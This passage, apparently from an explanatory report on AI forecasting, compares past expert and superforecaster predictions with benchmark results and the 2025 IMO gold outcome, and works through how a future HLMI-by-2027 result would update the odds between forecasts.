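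One reader pointed out that this subset contained only 15 problems, so each extra success adds almost seven percentage points. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five was a smaller advance than the jump in the record suggests. Still, GPT-5.2 reached the experts' figure for the end of 2030 nearly five years early. Domain experts and superforecasters in the Institute's 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

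The same tournament included a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). One such surprise is weak evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 2.3% probability should happen about once in 43 tries and the tournament had 172 questions. Their errors about AI's test scores were mostly in the same direction, which is stronger evidence.

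A different group did better with predictions for 2025, which the AI Futures Project helped to collect before the year began. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares these predictions with the results. The median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on the companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. This group's median for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, far earlier than the expert panel's date for AGI. A year of good benchmark forecasts tests only part of what the 2030 date depends on. People can predict next year's scores by extending a line, but the 2030 date also requires a view on which scores would amount to human-level intelligence.

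Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of when transformative AI, HLMI or AGI will arrive against an actual arrival. The earliest partial test is close, because Grace and colleagues' respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027. If it isn't feasible by then, the odds will shift modestly towards their forecast over one of 50%, by a factor of 1.8 (0.9 to 0.5), and slightly towards a forecast of 1% over theirs, by a factor of 1.1. If it is feasible by then, the evidence will be much stronger, favouring the 50% forecast over theirs by a factor of five and theirs over the 1% forecast by a factor of ten.
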